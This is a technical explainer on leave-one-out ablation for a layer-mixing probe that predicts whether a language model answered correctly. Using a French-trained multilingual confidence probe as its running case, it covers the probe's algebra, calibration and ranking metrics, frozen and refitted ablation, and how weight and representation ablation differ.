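# Leave-one-out ablation for attributing a probe's performance to model layers

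## Probes that read many layers at once

Leave-one-out ablation measures how much each part of a trained model contributes to its performance. An experimenter removes one part, or replaces it with something uninformative, and measures how much performance changes. Researchers use the method on probes, which are small models that predict some property from the internal activations of a larger model that stays fixed. Many probes read a single layer of the larger model. Others read all the layers together, and a good test result for one of these doesn't show which layers contributed to it.

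A recent example is a probe that predicts whether a language model has answered a question correctly. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained it on questions in French, then tested it in five other languages without further training. The probe has only about four thousand parameters, and a few lines of algebra describe it completely, so it is a convenient case for working out what an ablation measures.

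### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in the models discussed here is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 32 hidden states for every token, all of the same length.

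Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + gₗ(hidden states at layer l − 1)

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, and gₗ is everything that layer l computes. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and usually credit this view of the architecture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the hidden state after any layer is the initial vector plus the sum of all the updates so far, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition. The hidden state at layer 20 is thus the one at layer 19 plus a single update. Information can still disappear, because an update can cancel something that an earlier layer added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports evidence that some attention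 heads do this.

Averaging hidden states across layers requires their coordinates to line up, so that the 700th number at layer 10 measures roughly the same thing as the 700th number at layer 11. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) argues that they do, because a purely additive stream keeps the same basis from the first layer to the last. This seems too strong if read as a guarantee. Addition keeps the coordinates in place, but nothing in the architecture forces later layers to use a coordinate for the same purpose as earlier ones. Kyriakou and colleagues assume only approximate consistency, and they list as a limitation that attention and feed-forward blocks can rotate and mix the dimensions substantially.

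Late layers can also dominate a plain average because their residual-stream vectors are larger. The *Primer* cites a finding that the norm of these vectors grows exponentially with depth in several language models.

### Why read every layer

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the role of individual layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) summarises the method as training a classifier to predict a property from a model's representations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient, adds the products, and uses the sigmoid function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden state contains information about the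 property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, though the model itself may not use that information.

The usual practice, which *LPASS* (2025) describes for language models, is to place one such probe after each layer, which gives a curve of performance against depth. Anyone who wants a single predictor then has to pick one layer and loses whatever the others could have added. The best layer also depends on the task. In *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) let predictors draw on all 24 layers of a large speech model. The predictors for speaker identity relied mainly on layers up to about the twelfth, and those for phonemes and meaning relied on later ones.

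A layer-mixing probe avoids the choice of a single layer by reading a weighted average of all the hidden states and learning the weights during training. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, used this technique in ELMo, a method for supplying word vectors to other language-processing systems. Their underlying network, which they froze after pretraining, produced three layers of representation per word. For each task they learned an overall scaling factor and one weight per layer, with the weights positive and summing to one. On the development set of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, the system scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with only ELMo's top layer and 85.2 with the learned mixture. A version with a penalty that kept the weights close to a plain average scored 85.0. Most of the gain therefore came from adding ELMo vectors rather than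 from the exact mixture of layers.

Speech researchers then made the mixture standard. *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten speech tasks in which every pretrained model stays frozen and a small task-specific predictor reads a learned weighted sum of the model's hidden states. It uses a sum because the last layer is not always the best one. For tasks such as speaker identification and emotion recognition, the predictor was an average over time followed by a single linear step, which is very close to the probe in *Shared Doubt*. A larger evaluation of 33 models, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the learned sum does better than the last layer. It also found that the best single layer sometimes does better still, so mixing is only a convenient default.

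### The probe step by step

The probe takes the L hidden states of one token, where L is 32 or 36 depending on the model. It holds one adjustable number wₗ for each layer, and the softmax function turns these into layer weights:

αₗ = exp(wₗ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one. A layer can therefore gain share only if other layers lose it, and no layer can enter with a negative sign. The probe then forms the pooled vector, which is the weighted average of the hidden states:

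h̄ = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

The linear part consists of a vector v of 4,096 coefficients and a single number b, the bias. The probe multiplies v with the pooled vector entry by entry, sums the products (written v · h̄), adds b, and applies the sigmoid σ to get its confidence that the answer is correct:

p̂ = σ(v · h̄ + b)

The quantity inside the sigmoid is called the logit, z. Because both the averaging and the linear part are linear operations, their order does not matter. One can average the hidden states first and then apply v, or apply v to each hidden state separately and then average the results. The second order gives the form that Kyriakou and colleagues use for one of their ablations, and it is the more useful one here:

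z = Σₗ αₗ sₗ + b, where sₗ = v · hₗ

The layer score sₗ is the linear part's output for layer l alone, before weighting. Suppose a toy model has three layers, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, layer scores of 0.5, 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.4. The weighted scores are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding them to the bias gives a logit of 0.4, which the sigmoid turns into a confidence of about 0.60. Each weighted score is one layer's contribution to this prediction.

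The sum form also shows how restricted the probe is, since all layers share the same v. If correctness showed up along quite different directions at layers 10 and 30, v would have to be a compromise between them or fit one layer better than the other. A probe with separate coefficients for each layer would avoid this problem, but it would need 131,072 coefficients for a 32-layer model, while the layer-mixing probe has 4,129 parameters in total.

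### Questions, languages and training

The language models are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, with 36. The questions come from two collections with parallel translations. MKQA contains 10,000 open-ended questions in 26 languages. Kyriakou and colleagues kept 5,237 per language after removing duplicates, yes-or-no questions, questions without a usable reference answer and questions whose answer changes over time. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. To get open questions from it, they removed those whose wording depends on the answer options, then had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how well one could answer each remaining question without the options. They kept questions rated 8 or higher, which left 4,215 of the original 14,042.

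Both models answered in a few words. GPT-4.1, or its smaller version for part of Global-MMLU, then labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the probe learns to predict these labels. Two native speakers per language checked a sample of about 50 answers, and GPT-4.1's labels matched theirs in 90.3% of the cases where the two speakers agreed. The labels were least reliable in Japanese, where the judge labelled as correct only 62% of the answers that the annotators considered correct. That figure is rough because there were so few items per language, but it is a reason to read the Japanese results with some caution.

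The main experiments train the probe in French and test it in French, English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Training in French allows tests on one closely related language (Spanish) and several more distant ones. The models get most of the questions wrong. On MKQA, Llama answers 27% correctly in French, 38% in English and 14% in Japanese, and Qwen3 does worse in all three.

The probe has two versions, which read different tokens. One reads the last query token, which is the final token of the prompt. Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. The other version reads the last answer token, which is the final token of the model's reply. That token's hidden states can also reflect what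 the model answered. Two models, two datasets and two token positions make eight configurations, each with its own probe.

Because hidden states grow in size with depth, the study standardises every layer before passing it to the probe. For each coordinate of each layer, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both are computed on the French training examples and reused for every test language. In the formulas above, hₗ is this standardised hidden state. Every layer score therefore averages exactly zero over the French training set. The average may not be zero in Japanese, and an offset there would raise or lower the confidence of all Japanese answers together.

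Training starts with random coefficients in v and every wₗ at zero, which gives all layers equal weight (1/32 or 1/36). A penalty keeps v small but does not apply to the layer weights. Since correct answers are scarce, the training loss multiplies each one's contribution by the ratio of incorrect to correct answers, which is about 2.7 for Llama on French MKQA. This weighting also changes the probe's confidence values. With that factor, a probe that fitted the weighted loss perfectly would assign 50% to an answer with a 27% chance of being correct. This probably explains some of the miscalibration in the results.

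### Four ways to score the probe

Kyriakou and colleagues report four metrics, and an ablation can raise some while lowering others. Suppose the probe assigns confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 to two correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two incorrect ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. In the example, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

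AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a ranking puts correct answers near the top. At each correct answer in the list, one computes the share of answers so far that are correct, then averages these shares. Here they are 1/1 and 2/3, so AUPR is about 0.83. A random ranking scores close to the overall share of correct answers, which makes AUPR hard to compare between languages with different accuracy. A baseline in the study that gives every answer the same score reaches an AUPR of 0.58 for Qwen3 on MKQA, where only about 17% of answers are correct. That is the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 down to 0.17, so the score seems to come from the interpolation rather than from any ability to rank answers.

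The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. The example's score is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4, or about 0.19.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), this study sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. If 60 out of 100 answers with confidence near 0.8 are correct, that bin has a gap of about 0.2. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and lower is again better.

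AUROC and AUPR measure discrimination and depend only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying all logits by the same positive number, changes neither. Both operations can change ECE, which measures calibration. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, although the study groups it with calibration. A method can have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For Qwen3 on MKQA, a baseline that ignores the answer and always predicts the training accuracy has an average ECE of 0.04 but an AUROC of 0.5. The probe that reads the last answer token, tested in French, has a worse ECE of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82.

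### What the probe achieves

On MKQA with Qwen3 and the last answer token, the French-trained probe reaches an AUROC of 0.82 in Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. On Global-MMLU, its AUROC is between 0.72 and 0.75 in the five unseen languages, compared with 0.78 in French. The probability the model assigned to its answer, adjusted for length, ranks MKQA answers about as well as the probe or better in every language except French, Spanish and Russian, where the probe ranks them slightly better. The probe is more clearly ahead in calibration on MKQA, with an ECE between 0.12 and 0.24, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the length-adjusted probability.

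All of these numbers describe the probe as a whole, so they don't show which layers its performance comes from. For Qwen3, each confidence value comes from a sum of 36 weighted layer scores. The probe could reach a good AUROC whether a handful of layers supply nearly all the useful signal or many layers supply the same signal. The learned weights αₗ may not settle the question either, because it is doubtful whether a large weight means a large contribution.

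## What removing a layer measures

Leave-one-out ablation is one of several ways to rank a probe's layers. Many researchers instead use the learned weights, which require no computation beyond training. Others train a separate probe on every layer and compare the scores. These methods often rank the layers differently because each measures something different.

### The leave-one-out difference

Kyriakou and colleagues subtract the score of the changed probe from the score of the intact one, and take a positive result to mean that the layer helped. This works for AUROC and AUPR, where higher is better, but it fails for ECE and the Brier score. Suppose the intact probe has an ECE of 0.12 and the ablated one has 0.15. Calibration has got worse, so the layer was helping, yet the subtraction gives −0.03. A complete definition needs a factor that reverses the sign for such metrics:

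Δₗ = d × [P(M) − P(M₋ₗ)]

Here M is the intact probe, M₋ₗ is the same probe without layer l, and P is a metric computed on a fixed set of test examples. The factor d is +1 when higher values of P are better and −1 when lower values are better. The published formula omits d, but Kyriakou and colleagues plot degradation as positive for both ECE and AUROC, so they must have reversed the sign in practice.

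Other studies use the opposite convention, sometimes without saying so. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its measure as the difference between a full language model and one with a layer deleted, but reports drops in performance as negative numbers, such as −0.3 for accuracy on a commonsense benchmark.

Δ is in the units of its metric, so a Δ of 0.02 in AUROC is not comparable to a Δ of 0.02 in ECE. It also depends on the trained probe, the test set and how the layer is removed. If a layer gives every Japanese answer the same layer score, removing it cannot reorder those answers, so its Δ for AUROC in Japanese is zero. Its Δ for ECE may be nonzero, and the layer may still affect the ranking of Spanish answers. *Shared Doubt* removes three adjacent layers at a time, so each Δ it reports describes those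 three layers together.

A contrived example with two layers shows how Δ behaves. The probe gives each layer a weight of 0.5, and there are two correct and two incorrect answers:

| Answer | Layer 1 score | Layer 2 score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, A | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, B | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect, C | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect, D | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |

The weighted average ranks both correct answers above both incorrect ones, so the intact probe has an AUROC of 1. Without layer 2, the probe ranks the answers by layer 1 alone and gets three of the four pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. Without layer 1, it ranks them by layer 2 alone and does no better than guessing, for an AUROC of 0.5. Δ is 0.5 for layer 1 and 0.25 for layer 2. These add up to 0.75, although the intact probe's AUROC was only 0.5 higher than guessing would give. Δ values therefore don't divide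 a probe's performance into shares, and their sum over layers has no clear meaning.

### One probe per layer

Layer 2 in the example is useless on its own. It helps the mixture only by canceling something irrelevant in layer 1's score. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Ranking the layers by how well each does alone would put layer 2 last, yet deleting it would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

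Layer 30 may also predict correctness very well alone and still have a Δ near zero. This can happen because a neighbouring layer carries the same information, or because the shared v suits other layers better. A separate probe for layer 30 can use whatever direction works best there. Both numbers are correct, because single-layer performance measures how well a linear probe can predict correctness from layer 30, while Δ measures how much this particular mixture depends on that layer.

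Single-layer scores are still useful to someone who only wants a good predictor. Yang and colleagues tested individual layers on voice conversion, which turns one person's recording into another person's voice. They measured error as mel-cepstral distortion, where lower is better. The learned mixture over all layers of HuBERT Large, a speech model, had an error of 7.22, while the best single layer had 7.06. They recommend testing layers one by one for this task, though they tested only the odd-numbered layers themselves because of the computation required.

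### Reading the learned weights

Ashihara and colleagues used learned weights to identify each layer's contribution to a task, and found from those weights that speaker identity draws mainly on the first half of a large speech model. A layer with zero weight contributes nothing, but a nonzero weight does not determine a layer's contribution by itself, because the probe's logit contains the product αₗsₗ.

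A layer's influence on how the probe ranks answers depends on how much αₗsₗ varies from one answer to the next. Suppose layer 5 has a weight of 0.05 and layer scores with a standard deviation of 1, while layer 20 has a weight of 0.03 and layer scores with a standard deviation of 4. Their weighted scores then have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.12, so layer 20 moves the logit more than twice as much despite its smaller weight. The standard deviation of the weighted scores still doesn't measure a layer's usefulness, because the variation may be unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

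Differences in numerical scale between layers can make the learned weights misleading. Yang and colleagues noticed that the last layer of some large speech models had much smaller values than the other layers and received an extremely large weight. In one of these models, wav2vec 2.0, that layer held little useful information. They infer that the weights both even out the scales of the layers and select the informative ones.

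Suppose two layers are equally useful, and we shrink every value in the second to a hundredth of its size. For the two to contribute equally, the second now needs 100 times the weight of the first. Since the weights sum to one, the first layer gets about 0.01 and the second about 0.99. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the probe depends almost entirely on the second layer, even though removing either layer would have the same effect as before the shrinking.

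To eliminate this artefact, Yang and colleagues normalised each layer's features and retrained the predictors. Task performance stayed the same, so the change affected only the interpretation of the weights. They then reversed the sign of error metrics, so that higher always meant better, and compared the weights with the performance of individual layers using Spearman's ρ. This measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no consistent relationship.

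| Task | Correlation between layer weight and single-layer performance |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement | 0.711 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.371 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 |

They conclude that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting a model. For speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either of the two models they plotted. The weights also differed sharply between neighbouring layers that performed similarly. "Unreliable" seems to describe these results better than "uninformative", which they also use. Four of the five correlations are positive, and all five have p-values below 0.05, although the true uncertainty is probably larger because neighbouring layers aren't independent observations. The weights contain some information about which layers do well alone, but too little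 to rank the layers for three of the tasks.

Voice conversion is the exception, because layers with more weight tended to perform worse. A voice conversion system must handle speakers it never heard in training, and layers rich in speaker information let the original voice leak into the result. Such layers may help the system fit its training recordings but hurt it on new speakers. Yang and colleagues describe the leakage but don't test whether it explains the negative correlation. If it does, the problem is general, because training sets the weights and the test data don't affect them. The French-trained probe has the same weights whether it scores French or Japanese answers, while Δ can differ between the two. Δ can also show that a layer hurts performance, which the weights can't do because the softmax keeps them all positive. Removing some of the later layers improved the probe on unseen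 languages in some configurations.

The scale artefact may also affect the speaker-identity result. Ashihara and colleagues corrected the weights for their speaker models, whose layers have different sizes and first pass through a learned matrix. They multiplied each weight by the matrix's norm, which accounts for how much the matrix enlarges the features but not for how large the features were originally. The finding about the first half of the layers comes from WavLM Large, for which they describe no correction and which is one of the models where Yang and colleagues saw the artefact. The finding may well be right, but the weights are weak evidence for it.

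Kyriakou and colleagues avoid the obvious form of the problem by standardising every coordinate at every layer, but the layer scores can still differ in how much they vary. If v adds two coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1.4 when the coordinates vary independently and 2 when they are perfectly correlated. Layers whose coordinates are more strongly correlated along v can therefore have more influence at the same weight.

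### The dispute over BERT's layers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, for a range of linguistic tasks, using softmax layer weights in the style of ELMo. They summarised each set of weights by its centre of gravity, the weighted average of the layer numbers. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on layers 1 to 3 give a centre of 2.1. They reported that the tasks appear in the order of a traditional language-processing system, with parts of speech in the lower layers, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

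A centre of gravity has all the problems of the weights, and it can also fall on a layer that has no weight. If half the weight is on layer 1 and half on layer 3, the centre is at layer 2. As well as using the centre of gravity, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes that could read layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on up the model, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. This is the reverse of leave-one-out, and the order of addition matters. If layers 3 and 10 carry the same information, layer 3 gets the credit because it was added first, whereas leave-one-out would give little credit to either.

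Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this work and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using GridLoc, a probe they built to also account for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth. They therefore doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain BERT. This doubt applies to leave-one-out studies as well as to mixing weights, because even a study with perfectly measured Δ values assumes that the layer is the right unit to remove.

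There is little recent evidence on learned weights. In *VARAN*, Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) repeat that these weights don't track layer performance, but they cite earlier work and don't measure it again. They argue that a fixed weight can't reflect a layer that helps with some inputs and not others, so their method computes new weights for each input. Averaging Δ over a whole test set also hides these differences.

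Kyriakou and colleagues compare the learned weights with the effect of ablation, which is more relevant here. They find a correlation that persists in languages the probe wasn't trained on, though it's less consistent for calibration. This doesn't contradict the speech results, because Yang and colleagues compared the weights with how well each layer does alone. The weights are a reasonable first guess at Δ but a poor substitute for measuring it. Some correlation is expected because setting a weight to zero changes the probe more when the weight is large.

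### Removing a layer from the read-out or from the model

"Removing layer 20" can mean either stopping the probe from reading the hidden state at layer 20 or stopping the language model from running block 20. All the ablations in *Shared Doubt* are of the first kind. They take place after the language model has run, so they don't change its hidden states or its answer.

Read-out removal takes away less than the name suggests, because block 5's update stays in the residual stream at every later layer unless a later block cancels it. Leaving standardisation aside, one can work out how much weight block m's update has in the pooled vector by adding up the weights of all the layers that contain it:

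weight of block m's update = αₘ + αₘ₊₁ + … + α_L

If a read-out weights the 32 hidden states of a 32-layer model equally, block 5's update has a total weight of 0.875, because it is in 28 of them. Removing layer 5 from the read-out and rescaling the other weights leaves the update in 27 of the remaining 31, so its weight falls only to 0.871. For block 20, the weight falls from 0.406 to 0.387. Removing a layer takes out all of its block's update only if it is the last layer. Standardisation changes these numbers because it divides the same update by different amounts at different layers, but it doesn't remove the update from the later layers.

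A large Δ for layer 20 means that the probe gets information from the hidden state at layer 20 that it doesn't get from the others. Block 20 may not have computed that information. It could have entered the stream at block 12 and stayed there, and layer 20 might just be where v reads it most cleanly.

Deleting a block from the forward pass, the model's computation from input to output, also changes the update that every later block computes, because each receives a different input. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time by setting all its attention and feed-forward parameters to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, removing layer 15 or layer 18 caused large drops in accuracy on mathematics problems, and in versions of Qwen 2.5 7B the critical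 layer was layer 23. Across the two families, removing a critical layer reduced accuracy on these problems by 60 to 80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were 10 to 30%. Removing the first two layers of Llama left it unable to produce coherent text.

The measured effect of removing a layer from the forward pass also depends on how one scores the model. Song and colleagues deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on the MMLU exam. When they compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the model had to write out an answer, removing middle and deeper layers also hurt performance substantially. *Shared Doubt* examines the same two model families, but neither result confirms or refutes a claim about which hidden states are useful to a confidence probe, because the model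 may need an early block even if the hidden state right after it is a poor input for the probe.

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu et al., 2025) is the closest study to the running case because it combines forward-pass ablation with a probe of the same general kind. It covers eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 32 times, and a logistic probe learned to predict the share of correct answers (0.47, for example) from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. The probe therefore estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly before it gives an answer.

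They then replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward component at a time with zeros, ran the model again, and recorded its accuracy and the probe's average output. They hypothesized that the same components support answering and confidence, so a removal that changes one should change the other. They used the absolute change in the probe's output because severe damage to the model sometimes raised its confidence. This change predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The median R² was 0.33, so in a typical combination the prediction accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy between ablations. This supports some overlap between the components used for answering and those used for confidence.

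This probe reads only the last layer, so leave-one-out over the layers it reads would be pointless. Removing a layer affects the probe only through the model's own computation. In *Shared Doubt*, the answers and their labels stay fixed during an ablation, so a lower AUROC can only come from the probe. In the forward-pass experiment, the damaged model gives different answers, and the probe has to be judged on those. It may still predict accurately which answers are correct, even if fewer of them are. The probe's average output predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance in 27 of the 38 combinations.

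Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late feed-forward component can destroy the model's general ability to produce language, so that accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to the question. Read-out ablation has its own problems with dummies and rescaled weights, but it can't break the language model.

### Keeping the trained probe or fitting a new one

After removing a layer from the read-out, an experimenter can keep the trained probe or train a new one on the remaining layers. The first option, a frozen ablation, keeps v, b and the relative sizes of the other weights, so it shows how much this probe relies on the layer. The second, a refitted ablation, shows whether a new probe can compensate for the missing layer by using the remaining ones.

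In the two-layer example, the frozen probe's AUROC drops by 0.25 without layer 2, because v picks up something irrelevant in layer 1 that layer 2 cancels. A new probe fitted without layer 2 might find another direction in layer 1 that avoids the irrelevant part. Its AUROC could return to 1, making the refitted Δ zero. In that case, the original probe relied on layer 2 even though the information was available without it.

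For the quantity that training minimises, which is the loss plus the penalty on v, the two kinds of ablation have a fixed order. Assume that training always finds the best possible settings. Then:

loss with all layers ≤ loss after refitting ≤ loss after frozen ablation

The first inequality holds because the full probe can match the refitted one as closely as needed by bringing the missing layer's weight near zero. The second holds because the frozen probe with its rescaled weights is one of the probes that refitting can produce, so refitting can't do worse. On the training data, refitting therefore can't increase the measured importance of a layer. Neither inequality is guaranteed on test data or for AUROC, where a refitted probe can beat the full one and removing a layer without refitting can improve the result.

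Both methods resemble older ones in statistics. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001), a paper on combining many decision trees. For each tree, he took the examples left out of its training, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and measured how much the error rose. The tree does not change, so this is a frozen ablation. Kyriakou and colleagues do much the same when they shuffle a layer's scores among the test examples.

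In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018) proposed a refitting method called leave-one-covariate-out. They fit one model with all the covariates (input variables) and another without the covariate in question, then compare the two models' errors on held-out data. The difference measures how much the covariate adds under a given fitting procedure, regardless of how the first model used it.

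Hooker, Erhan and colleagues gave the main argument for refitting in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). To test methods meant to find the important pixels in an image, they took both the training and test images, blanked out the pixels each method picked, retrained the classifier, and measured how much worse it performed. This procedure is known as remove-and-retrain. Without retraining, a classifier may fail on a partly blanked image because it never saw one in training, even if enough information remains.

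The same concern applies to a frozen probe, because its v was trained with all the layers included. Part of a frozen Δ may come from the mismatch between v and the altered mixture rather than from lost information. Refitting removes the mismatch but yields a different probe, whose score is poor evidence about how the first one worked. The frozen version is therefore the one to use for explaining a deployed probe's errors, while refitting is better for testing whether a probe that needs less compute could do without the upper layers.

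### What the word "causal" covers

Kyriakou and colleagues present their ablations as a test of whether the layer weights causally affect performance. They take the framework from Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose *Causal Abstraction* concerns using interventions to explain neural networks. The test is causal in a narrow sense, because the experimenter changes one part of the probe, holds everything else fixed except for any rescaling of the other weights, and observes a different score. A correlation between weights and scores wouldn't establish that the weights affect performance.

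For a probe this simple, the formula for the logit already guarantees that changing a layer's weight changes the output whenever that layer's score differs from the average of the others. Showing that the output changes is therefore a modest result. The experiment also measures the size and direction of the effect on a metric, which depend on the test data and can't be determined from the formula alone.

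Removing a layer affects only the probe. The probe reads the last answer token after the language model has finished answering, so it has no effect on the answer. A large Δ for the middle layers therefore can't show that the language model uses those hidden states to judge its own reliability, or that it makes any such judgement. The hidden states might differ between correct and incorrect answers for an incidental reason, such as how common the topic is. The probe would use that difference, and ablation would show that the probe depends on it.

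To support a claim about what the language model uses, an experimenter has to change the model and measure what it then does. Teplica and colleagues did both, measuring the model's accuracy along with the probe's output. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question and then restored the model's original hidden state at a single position. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the position of the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google". They saw this often when the answer appeared in the question. More generally, their interventions affected the probe more than the model's answer. An experimenter who measured only the probe's output, as in read-out ablation, would have overestimated how much those hidden states mattered to the model.

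## Removing a layer's weight or replacing its representation

A frozen ablation keeps the trained coefficients, but the experimenter still has to choose what replaces the missing layer. Kyriakou and colleagues use two procedures. Weight ablation removes the layer from the average and redistributes its weight among the remaining layers. Representation ablation keeps the layer's weight but replaces its hidden state with a dummy that carries no information about the current example. The two can give quite different Δ values for the same layer, and for a linear probe the reason follows from a little algebra.

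### Weight ablation

Let W be the set of layers to remove, which may be one layer or a window of several. Weight ablation has four steps:

1. Set the adjustable number wₗ to minus infinity for every layer in W.
2. Apply the softmax again. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the layers in W get zero weight and the other weights again sum to one.
3. Recompute the logit of every test example with the new weights, keeping v and b.
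4. Compute the metric and compare it with the intact probe's.

Write A for the total weight that the removed layers had. The softmax now divides the surviving exponentials by a smaller total, so each surviving weight grows from αₗ to αₗ / (1 − A), and their relative sizes stay the same. If R is the surviving sum, meaning the sum of αₗsₗ over the layers outside W with their original weights, the new logit is

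z_weight = R / (1 − A) + b

Division by 1 − A, where A is the removed layers' total weight, applies to the layer scores but not to the bias. With 36 equal weights and a window of three layers, A is 0.083 and the division increases the remaining layers' weighted sum by 9%. If those three layers held 30% of the weight, the increase would be 43%.

Dividing R by 1 − A gives the same result as keeping all the original weights and setting each removed layer's score to R / (1 − A), the weighted average of the remaining layers' scores for that example. Weight ablation therefore also uses a dummy value, which differs from one example to the next. This value will be close to the removed layers' actual scores when the layers' scores are mostly similar.

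### Representation ablation

The second procedure leaves the weights alone:

1. Compute the layer score sₗ for every test example and every layer.
2. For each layer in W, draw a random permutation of the test examples, using a separate permutation for each layer.
3. Give every example the score that the permutation assigns to it, which came from some other example.
4. Recompute the logits with the original weights and bias, then compute the metric.

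With s̃ₗ for the borrowed score, the logit becomes

z_rep = R + Σ αₗ s̃ₗ + b, where the sum runs over the layers in W

Replacing a layer's score with another example's has the same effect as replacing the layer's whole hidden state with that example's, because the probe uses the hidden state only to compute the score.

The first version of *Shared Doubt* calls the replacement a dummy, but its appendix shows that it is another example's score. The later version more clearly describes the step as shuffling. The appendix first describes the replacement scores as sampled independently from the test set, but its formula uses a permutation. The difference matters slightly because a permutation uses every score exactly once, which leaves the layer's average over the test set unchanged.

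Kyriakou and colleagues chose this dummy to remove what a layer contributes about a specific example without adding information that would unfairly distort the probe's performance. The borrowed score removes the example's own information, but it also adds variation unrelated to the example, which has its own drawback.

### Kinds of dummy

The simplest dummy is a vector of zeros, which gives a layer score of zero in this probe. After standardisation, it is also the average hidden state of the French training examples, so zero ablation here is the same as mean ablation with the French mean.

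Removing a layer's weight and replacing its representation with zeros are no longer equivalent if the experimenter inserts the zeros before standardising. A coordinate with a training mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would then reach the probe as −6, a very unusual value. Added up over 4,096 coordinates, such values could produce a large layer score, though it would be the same for every example.

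Other dummy values include the average over the test language, another example's hidden state, and a constant that the experimenter tunes to do as little damage as possible. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Replacing a value with a constant, such as zero or the mean, or with a random example's value is total ablation. Adding random noise to the original value is only partial, since some of the original remains.

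Weight ablation isn't total by this definition, because the representation it implicitly substitutes for the removed layer's depends on the current example. But that substitute is computed from the remaining layers, so it gives the probe no new information.

### Why most choices give the same ranking

Suppose the dummy's score is a constant for each removed layer, and let C be the total of these constants after weighting. The possible logits are then

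- R / (1 − A) + b for weight ablation
- R + b for a zero dummy
- R + C + b for any other constant dummy

Each of these increases with R, as long as the removed layers didn't hold all the weight. All three therefore rank the test examples in the order of R. AUROC and AUPR depend only on that order, so a layer's Δ on either metric is the same for weight ablation, zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with any other constant.

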